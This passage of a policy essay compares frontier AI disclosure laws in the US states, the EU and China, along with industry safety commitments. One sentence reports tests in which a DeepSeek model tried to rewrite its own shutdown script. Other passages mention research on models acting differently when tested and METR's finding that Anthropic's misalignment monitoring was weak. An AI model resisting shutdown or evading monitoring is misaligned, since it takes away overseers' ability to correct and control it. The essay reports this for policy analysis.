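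New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same thresholds as California but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 27 March and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

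Illinois went further in July, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, but that the framework and audit duties start a year later. The law firm argues that the three states have together set a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. New York may follow Illinois on audits, as a bill from May, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act.

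### Federal bills and the override of state law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace much of this with national rules. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out two upper tiers, both measured over 36 months:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a risk framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit.
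- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to unredacted records.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying the suspension would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

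Under the three state laws, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The federal bill drops that condition, which matters for rivalry between countries. If a foreign intelligence service copied an American company's weights, the company would have to report the theft even if nobody was hurt.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, Roll Call reported in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill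 would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Congress has moved slowly on AI bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

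### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers must keep technical documentation for the European Commission's AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

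A company with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure its weights and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

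Companies can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a risk framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Those that do not sign must show that they comply in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Commission's first list of signatories included none of the leading Chinese developers.

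China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and have no compute threshold. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, as a popular chatbot could, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can demand details of the training data and algorithms but must protect trade secrets. The public can see a list of approved services but not the assessments. Since September 2025, separate rules have required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files.

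China's security assessment and the American laws cover different dangers. The Chinese national standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and most of the others concern discrimination, commercial wrongs, personal rights and reliability. A complete assessment filed in Beijing may therefore contain little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

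| Law | Who must disclose | Main recipients | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500m revenue | Public; Office of Emergency Services | $1m per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Public; Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Public; emergency agency and attorney general; auditor | $1m, then $3m | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 |
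| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ operations, with tiers by revenue and spending | Public; Commerce Department; auditor or verifier | $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an emergency order | Bill |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Public; AI Office; companies using the model | 3% of turnover or €15m | In force |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Public services in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of service, plus penalties under other laws | In force |

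Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois penalties.

### Legal routes across a border

Most of these laws apply to foreign companies that serve customers where the law is in force. A developer in Beijing that sells to customers in Paris has to follow the EU's rules and appoint a representative in the EU. China's regulator can likewise have foreign services blocked if they break its rules. The FRONTIER Act would cover any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model, which would include a Chinese company with American customers.

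The bill's wording might let a Chinese developer avoid the higher tiers. The bill counts only development spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", so the developer could argue that the salaries and Huawei chips it paid for at home do not count towards the $1 billion threshold. Imported Nvidia chips probably would count.

The United States has previously used access to its markets to make China open records. China had long refused to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets among other reasons. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges. Beijing agreed in August 2022 to allow inspections, and American inspectors examined two audit firms in Hong Kong that autumn. In December the US audit regulator announced that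 it had obtained complete access for the first time.

That threat worked because Chinese companies badly wanted American investors. The two countries have much less of this leverage over each other in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in mainland China, so Beijing learns nothing about them from its filing rules. Chinese developers have American users, but many of those users download the models for free. This kind of pressure may work better in Europe, since companies from both countries want customers there.

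A government has more power over companies with offices on its territory, where it can question staff, seize documents and protect employees who report wrongdoing. Neither California nor New York can send investigators to a laboratory in Hangzhou. California's SB 53 doesn't define its territorial reach, but it is effective against the largest American laboratories partly because they are headquartered there. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* connects that provision to the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far one state can burden trade with others.

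Governments can use chips and cloud services to reach developers who sell nothing abroad. A government can make reporting a condition of exporting chips, or require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips to train a large model. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. A bill in the previous US Congress would have put frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing under a single AI Safety Review Office. These measures do not reach models trained on Chinese-made or smuggled chips.

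Duplicate reporting burdens even companies that are willing to disclose. Regulators can reduce this burden by accepting a report made under another law. California and New York can do this for incident reports if a federal rule is at least as strict. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a broader version, but the federal rule must also require comparable audits. All three clauses cover only federal rules, so California could not accept a report filed in Brussels or Beijing as a substitute.

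Recognising a foreign report would save the company work, but it would not by itself give the second regulator any information. For that, the two regulators need permission to exchange confidential files. The EU's law lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. California and Illinois list the bodies to which officials may pass incident reports: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's looser wording allows transfers to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, though the drafters may have meant only American agencies.

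A reciprocity clause would go further by having each country share more information as the other does the same. An American regulator could send its Chinese counterpart the methods American companies use to test for biological risk. Once it had received comparable methods, it could share results and then incident reports. Small steps would limit each side's loss if the other stopped sharing. SB 53 contains no such clause, and Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention one. US states would also struggle to run such an exchange because the Constitution restricts their agreements with foreign governments.

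Reciprocity also requires someone to judge whether two disclosures are comparable. A government could answer a detailed incident report with a long document with nothing useful in it. Governments that exchange disclosures would also be trading their companies' secrets, and the companies might respond by writing down less.

### One model in four settings

Suppose a company in a secretive country has annual revenue of $2 billion and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company exceeds every compute threshold in these laws, as well as California's revenue threshold.

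**Sold abroad.** If the company sells the model in Europe and the United States, it must file in both. The EU could fine it up to $60 million, which is 3% of its turnover, or order it to withdraw the model. But European officials would rely largely on documents that the company wrote. They can demand access to the model and test it, but they cannot search the company's servers at home for a failed test that it left out. The company's own government may also restrict what it can share. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the demands become too unwelcome, the company can leave the European market and keep the model.

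On paper, these laws still apply to a developer that releases its model's weights for free. SB 53 counts making a model available to others for use or copying as deployment, and the EU's definition of supplying the market includes free supply. In practice, a company with no foreign sales or offices has little reason to fear a foreign fine, and regulators cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The American company that hosts the download does not take on the developer's duties, because it is not the developer. Outsiders can at least test the weights themselves.

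Compute thresholds can also miss capable open models. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in late 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Newer models are larger, but outsiders can make this estimate only if the developer publishes both numbers. In a review due by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers.

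Suppose a company outside the United States sells an older model in New York but keeps its best one at home, using it only internally to speed up its research. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from the internal use of a large developer's "frontier models" without specifying where they are, so on a literal reading California could demand a summary for the hidden model. A court might well refuse to apply a state law to work done entirely in another country. New York's law would not reach the hidden model, because nobody develops, deploys or operates it there. The FRONTIER Act probably would not either, because it defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce".

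The EU AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and an explanatory passage in the Act excludes models used only for internal processes that affect neither customers nor people's rights. China's Interim Measures also exempt research that companies do not offer to the public. Under these rules, even the company's own regulator may therefore have no record of an unreleased model, although officials could ask about it in other ways. Foreign governments would have to rely on chip and cloud records, if the company used American hardware or rented computing. Those records could indicate the size of a training run but not what the model can do.

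Almost no disclosure law applies to a model trained by an army or intelligence service. New York and Illinois define the "person" who must report as a nongovernmental one, and the EU excludes military, defence and national-security uses. A foreign government would ignore a demand from California. The three American state laws also protect American secrets, because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful federal activity, so a Chinese official would learn nothing from them about the Pentagon's models. These state-run programmes are the ones that worry a rival most, and learning about them takes a treaty or observation from outside.

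### Who sees what

When a law reaches a developer, lawmakers still have to decide how much each reader should see. Most of these laws use tiered disclosure, which gives the public a summary and gives a regulator or evaluator more detail. For example, if a company finds that its model helps novices with a difficult step in making a pathogen, the public might read that the model crossed the company's threshold for biological risk and that the company added safeguards. A regulator might receive the test scores and a description of the method. An evaluator might see the questions and the model's answers, and rerun the test.

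Tiered disclosure reduces the trade-off between transparency and security because the people who check the result are not the people who might misuse it. It also makes a developer's honesty harder to judge from outside, since outsiders can't tell whether a redacted paragraph hides a recipe for a weapon or an embarrassing failure. Under SB 53, companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

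Illinois uses the auditor to deal with this problem. The bill's engrossed text, which predates the version the governor signed, entitles the auditor to unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer then publishes the audit report with redactions. State officials can ask to see the report, but their copy may also be redacted, so a private auditor may see more than the government that ordered the audit. The FRONTIER Act would give regulators more access. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), developers could keep sensitive material confidential but would have to give the regulator unredacted copies, and assessment reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

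Two American companies have gone beyond what these laws require by letting evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

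In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter in a fast race, because a warning is much less useful once a company has released the model.

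An evaluator can tell the public what confidential evidence shows without publishing it, as METR did with Anthropic. In October METR reviewed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

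Unlike a bank examiner, however, METR has no legal powers and relies on the access Anthropic agreed to give. Neither company has to admit an evaluator chosen by Beijing, and Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American nonprofit. They might trust it more when it criticises its host, as METR did. For both governments to take a report seriously, each would need some say in choosing the evaluators, and the evaluators would need comparable access to companies in both countries.

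### Whether disclosure burdens only the honest

Critics of disclosure rules argue that honest companies will report their failures and suffer bad publicity and lost sales, while dishonest ones will leave failures out of their reports. The objection is stronger across borders, since an American developer must comply while a Chinese developer with no American business does not have to file.

The size of the penalties lends the critics some support. Suppose hiding a bad test result is worth $10 million to a company and the only penalty is California's maximum of $1 million. Under the inequality for deterring cheats, if the company gains nothing extra from honesty, the chance of detection would have to be at least 10/11, or 91%, to deter it. If the penalty were $100 million, which a violation could reach after a hundred days under the FRONTIER Act, a 9% chance would be enough. For companies worth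 hundreds of billions of dollars, California's fine matters mainly because of the scandal it would bring.

Companies can still lie in their disclosures, but these laws make lying riskier. Without a disclosure law, a company can stay silent about a test without breaking any rule. SB 53 requires large developers to report their results and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars companies from punishing employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. A company that files a false report therefore depends on everyone who saw the real result staying silent. From 2028, auditors could also expose false reports in Illinois.

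Disclosure laws also create less extra work for honest companies than the objection implies. The leading American laboratories published risk frameworks before California's SB 53 required them, and the law accepts the documents they issue with new models as transparency reports. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. OpenAI may have preferred one national law to a growing number of state laws, but it would probably not have volunteered a plan if it expected disclosure to cripple its business.

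Disclosure laws are much harder to enforce against foreign developers. Employees in a secretive country may have no legal protection if they contact a foreign regulator, and American auditors cannot enter their laboratory. The remaining pressure is commercial. A government could refuse to buy from any company that uses a model whose developer has not filed, or forbid cloud companies to host that developer's models for paying customers. A developer that did not file would then lose foreign business, even if it gave its weights away, though anyone with enough hardware could still download and run the model privately.

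## Whether American disclosure practices spread abroad

Foreign disclosure laws have little power over a developer that does no business abroad, but such a developer may still copy what other companies publish. One argument for American disclosure is that the leading AI companies are American, so American rules and habits shape what people expect a responsible developer to publish. Developers elsewhere follow because they want to look responsible. If that is right, an American company that reports a safety test also leads its rivals to reveal more.

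In *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, Knight (2025), a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, made a version of this case for governments. Knight wanted Washington to shape other countries' rules, take a larger part in writing international standards and encourage American companies to release open models. On this view, influence requires effort, and Knight complained that the American delegation to the February 2025 Paris AI summit held few bilateral meetings and refused to sign the joint statement.

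American companies still mostly lead AI development, though only by a few months. It is harder to show that developers abroad follow their disclosure practices. Two developers can publish similar documents because one copied the other, because the same regulator asked both, or because both noticed the same danger. Timing, borrowed wording, and how a company acts when publishing is against its interests all help to distinguish these causes.

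### Copying frameworks and reports

The safety framework is the clearest example of an American disclosure practice that spread abroad, although it took two foreign governments to spread it. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the practice from that month. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea, the hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, persuaded companies from several continents to promise to publish frameworks too. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, traces that promise to the three companies' frameworks.

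Chinese researchers also follow Western safety work closely. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* says recent Chinese papers match Western ones almost one for one on subjects such as self-replication and models that behave differently when they detect a test. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* argued in June 2026 that Chinese laboratories also take their vocabulary and definition of the frontier from Silicon Valley.

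Chinese companies have been more selective. They publish technical reports much like American ones but usually leave out the safety results, as the SemiAnalysis count showed. A scientist risks little by copying a research topic and may gain citations, but a company that publishes a bad test result may lose customers. If its competitors at home don't publish their results, they put no pressure on it to publish its own.

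### Who kept the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to assess its models' risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Under the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, companies should also be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Nobody could penalise a company that failed to publish them.

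METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks who published a framework. Sorted by home country, its list stood as follows in December 2025.

| Home country | Published a framework | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu (Z.ai) |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
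| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral |

IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the eleven American signatories therefore kept the promise to publish, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories did. Political secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since the French company Mistral also missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute found that neither Mistral nor China's Z.ai had published a framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

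The deadline seems to have worked on companies that were already willing. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of all the frameworks appeared that year, and METR's list from March 2025 already contains the same twelve companies. No other signatory joined them over the following nine months. Companies that had missed the deadline faced few consequences after the summit.

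Publishing a framework is also the easiest of the commitments to keep. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found many promises too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. xAI's record shows that publication can mean little. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. The following July, the institute's graders gave xAI a D for its framework, one step above the D- they gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published one. The graders gave the two Chinese companies some credit for Chinese regulation, but they also criticized xAI because nothing in its procedures tied a breached threshold to a decision about release.

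The companies that began the practice have been retreating from its most demanding part, the pledge to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese developer that copied current American practice would copy that condition too, so imitation could lower standards as well as raise them.

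### What Chinese developers promised, and why

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed their own AI Safety Commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw a surprising consensus with Western developers. China Media Project objected that the Communist Party's aims constrain what Chinese companies can do, and that freer societies would consider parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety unsafe. The two readings are compatible because Singer compares the wording of the promises, which is similar, while the objection concerns who can hold the companies to them and for what purpose.

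CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, is central to corporate safety commitments as well as to standards and testing, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. In July 2025 companies renewed the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from that round.

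DeepSeek is therefore a good test case. It never signed in Seoul and it skipped the second Chinese round, yet in December 2026 it published a risk policy. Several influences are visible in the document:

- Its general form, with dangerous capabilities sorted into tiers that govern release, goes back to the American frameworks of 2023.
- Its title refers to "systemic risk", which is the EU's legal term. National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes the policy as treating "frontier risk" as another name for the same thing. The four dangers it covers are also very nearly the four that the EU's code of practice tells signatories to assess, though the code adds radiological and nuclear weapons.
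- Its red lines draw on a framework that Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote together, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports.
- Its ethics committee must have at least seven members, the minimum that Chinese rules on research ethics have set since 2023.

The timing of DeepSeek's policy suggests domestic pressure. ChinaTechNews notes that it came about a week after Concordia AI published tests in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's filters and 12% with them. Beijing had also been raising its expectations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covered catastrophic risks and open models more extensively than the first. A third version followed in September 2026, the same month that Concordia AI's *AI Safety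 in China* newsletter reported warnings from the AI regulator about loss of control and biological misuse. The newsletter's autumn issues also cover a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, limits on hacking by Moonshot's Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance, so DeepSeek was acting alongside its domestic competitors.

None of this rules out indirect American influence. AI Frontiers describes the Shanghai laboratory's framework as building on global practice. The laboratory has since published its own risk assessments, one of which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated in February. But a Chinese company can now cite a Chinese authority for these ideas, which is probably easier than citing Anthropic.

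Domestic pressure does not necessarily lead to public disclosure, however. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk. ChinAI found that most of CAICT's reported results are anonymised, so readers can tell that some Chinese models carry high risks but not which ones. DeepSeek could have given its policy only to regulators. It may have published a summary to reassure customers, including foreign ones, although the company's stated reasons concern the benefits of open models.

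American companies also affect DeepSeek's policy in a way that doesn't involve imitation. The best closed models, most of which are American, set the boundary of the policy's strictest tier. When an American company releases a stronger model, a DeepSeek model awaiting approval can drop into a lower tier without having changed.

### Government institutes and technical standards

Governments can spread a practice by agreeing on how to carry it out. At Seoul they agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes, as TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. If two members test for the same danger in the same way, each can use the other's results. Knight wanted Washington to keep leading the network. In 2025 the Trump administration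 instead removed "safety" from the American institute's name, and that December the members renamed the network to emphasise measurement.

China was never a member of the network. It launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the association's emergence pivotal for Chinese governance of frontier AI. American testing methods can still reach China through published research or the International Organization for Standardization, where both countries take part. But the network cannot bring Chinese practice into line with its members' while China is outside it.

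Chinese bodies are also acting on AI safety without waiting for foreign standards. When the agent software OpenClaw spread through China, the country's main AI standards committee drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing it safely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed commitments on the safety of AI agents.

Technical standards mostly govern methods, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could adopt an American test of whether a model helps users with pathogens and run it exactly as prescribed without disclosing the score.

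### Chips, investors and customers

Conditions on American technology might explain why G42, an Abu Dhabi company, is on METR's list. G42 needs American licences for advanced chips, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024 under assurances that involved both governments. G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month later and published a framework. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, signed the commitments but did not publish a framework. This difference is consistent with American leverage, but two organisations are too few to prove it, and G42 had commercial reasons to look trustworthy anyway.

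The United States has restricted China's access to chips rather than offering them in exchange for information. A developer that expects to be refused chips no matter what it discloses gains nothing by disclosing. The same problem has arisen with models. Another ChinaFile contributor writes that Chinese officials sought access to Anthropic's Mythos because they wanted to understand what it could do to Chinese networks, but did not get it. Beijing might have shared safety records in exchange for limited access, though granting it would have carried obvious risks.

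Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI's evaluation of its GLM-5.2 model. Five months later, it still had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, though the Future of Life Institute judged it more transparent than its Chinese peers. Investor pressure has so far had less effect than might be expected, but five months is a short time in which to judge it.

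Customers have mostly favored capable models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the best American models on capability but far behind them on safety. Axios reported that the model won praise from Silicon Valley's elite for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agent work. If sophisticated American buyers do not insist on safety documents, a Chinese developer has little commercial reason to write them.

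### A rival example

The American example also carries less prestige than it did in 2023. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model anyone could download. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a prominent coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Chan says in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* that Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate open models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* contrasts this with American companies that keep even their trailing models closed, and suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favorably.

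A developer in Brazil or Indonesia deciding what openness requires can follow the American example of publishing long safety documents or the Chinese example of releasing model weights. Open weights are more useful to a programmer. Meinhardt and colleagues expect widespread adoption of Chinese open-weight models to affect how countries govern AI and whom they rely on for it.

American federal policy has become hard to imitate because it keeps changing. The Trump administration began by opposing restrictions on frontier laboratories. After Mythos appeared in April 2026, it issued an executive order for voluntary government review in the 30 days before a release. By September, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* was calling the arrangement strident and only nominally voluntary, while President Trump continued to reject any slowdown. Companies show their models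 to officials, but the public learns little. A foreign government that copied the current system would therefore be adopting confidential review, which is closer to China's filing rules than to California's law.

Ideas may also spread from abroad to the United States. Chinese legal scholars have drafted a model AI law that would penalise companies for retaliating against employees who report safety problems, with a minimum payment of twelve months' wages. According to ChinaFile, that protection covers more kinds of complaint than the EU's AI Act does.

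The competing American and Chinese programmes were on display at the summits of 2026, where Brookings saw a widening divide between the two countries (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). In July, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, along with the leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) presented China as filling a space that the United States had left by turning away from its allies. Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to work on governance rules and technical standards (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*). Just Security, comparing the two countries' 2025 action plans, interpreted this multilateralism as a direct response to American export controls. Attending a conference doesn't mean that a government will adopt the host's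 rules, but countries can now get a say in AI governance without going through Washington.

An idea's American origins can count against it in Beijing. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that when several American executives renewed their calls for slower development in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". A disclosure practice may have a better chance in China if a Chinese institution or an international body proposes it.

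### Data protection and money laundering

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is an older example of transparency rules spreading across borders. Since May 2018, it has applied to companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Many multinationals found it cheaper to follow the European rules everywhere than to run separate systems, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Governments also had an incentive to strengthen their protections, because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protections it judges adequate. The EU gave Japan that approval in 2019, after Japan added extra safeguards for European data.

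Europe's data-protection rules spread abroad even though most of the leading internet companies were American. This weakens the claim that disclosure norms come from whichever country has the best AI developers. The regulation had force because companies did not want to leave a large market and because treating European customers differently was costly. Other countries also adopted the form of the rules more than their substance. China's data-protection law of 2021 resembles the European one in many of its provisions but leaves the Chinese state with broad access to data.

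The EU's AI Act has some of the same influence abroad. Anything published under it, such as a company's safety framework, can also be read in Beijing and Washington. Confidential reports to the AI Office do not spread this way, and a developer can keep its best model out of Europe more easily than a social network can give up European users. The Act also has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decision for frontier models. The EU could create one by accepting safety reports from countries with comparable rules, which would give other governments a reason to adopt such rules.

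The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a closer precedent for dealing with secretive states. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. Officials from other countries review each member's laws, visit to check whether they work in practice, and publish a report. The FATF then names countries with serious failings on public lists. The first list, published in June 2000, included fifteen jurisdictions, among them the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Russia and Israel. Israel passed a law against money laundering that August, which led to the creation of the authority that Wagman later headed. In all, the FATF listed 23 jurisdictions over two years, and it had removed all of them by October 2006.

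The lists had force because banks acted on them. A bank that deals with a listed country must make more checks and may decide that the business isn't worth the trouble. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the FATF's milder "grey list" reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The threat of listing works poorly against countries that are already cut off, such as North Korea, and those too important to shun. In 2016 reviewers found that the United States did not comply with the standard on revealing who owns companies, but it was never listed.

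Wagman, who also chaired the FATF's risk group, draws on that career in arguing for an AI pact that doesn't depend on trust. The FATF's system of peer review looks transferable to AI. China and the United States are both members, and both have let foreign officials assess how well they supervise their banks. Reviewers of AI oversight could similarly ask whether the regulator receives test results, whether it can stop a release, and what it did about the last serious incident, all without seeing a model's weights. Because they would be checking the regulator, they could still miss a secret state programme.

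The FATF's lists are harder to reproduce, since AI has no equivalent of the banks that act on them. Chip suppliers and cloud companies come closest, but the United States already restricts what they may sell to China, so listing China would add little new pressure. The FATF also decides by consensus, and neither the United States nor China would readily agree to its own listing. Lists would work better for countries such as France and the United Arab Emirates, whose developers need foreign chips, customers and capital. The Future of Life Institute already publishes grades that could serve as a rough list, but no cloud company or insurer has to act on a failing grade.

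## What can be detected from outside without a country's consent

Even a developer that discloses nothing needs buildings, electricity, chips and staff, and other countries can look for these without its permission. In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own tools for observing another state from outside, such as satellites and signal interception. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) applies the term to AI, where it covers any method that a nation can use unilaterally.

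### The precedent of counting missiles

Reconnaissance satellites helped end the American fear of a "missile gap", which was based on overestimates of Soviet missile numbers in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane in May 1960, but it could not stop the satellites, which began returning film that August.

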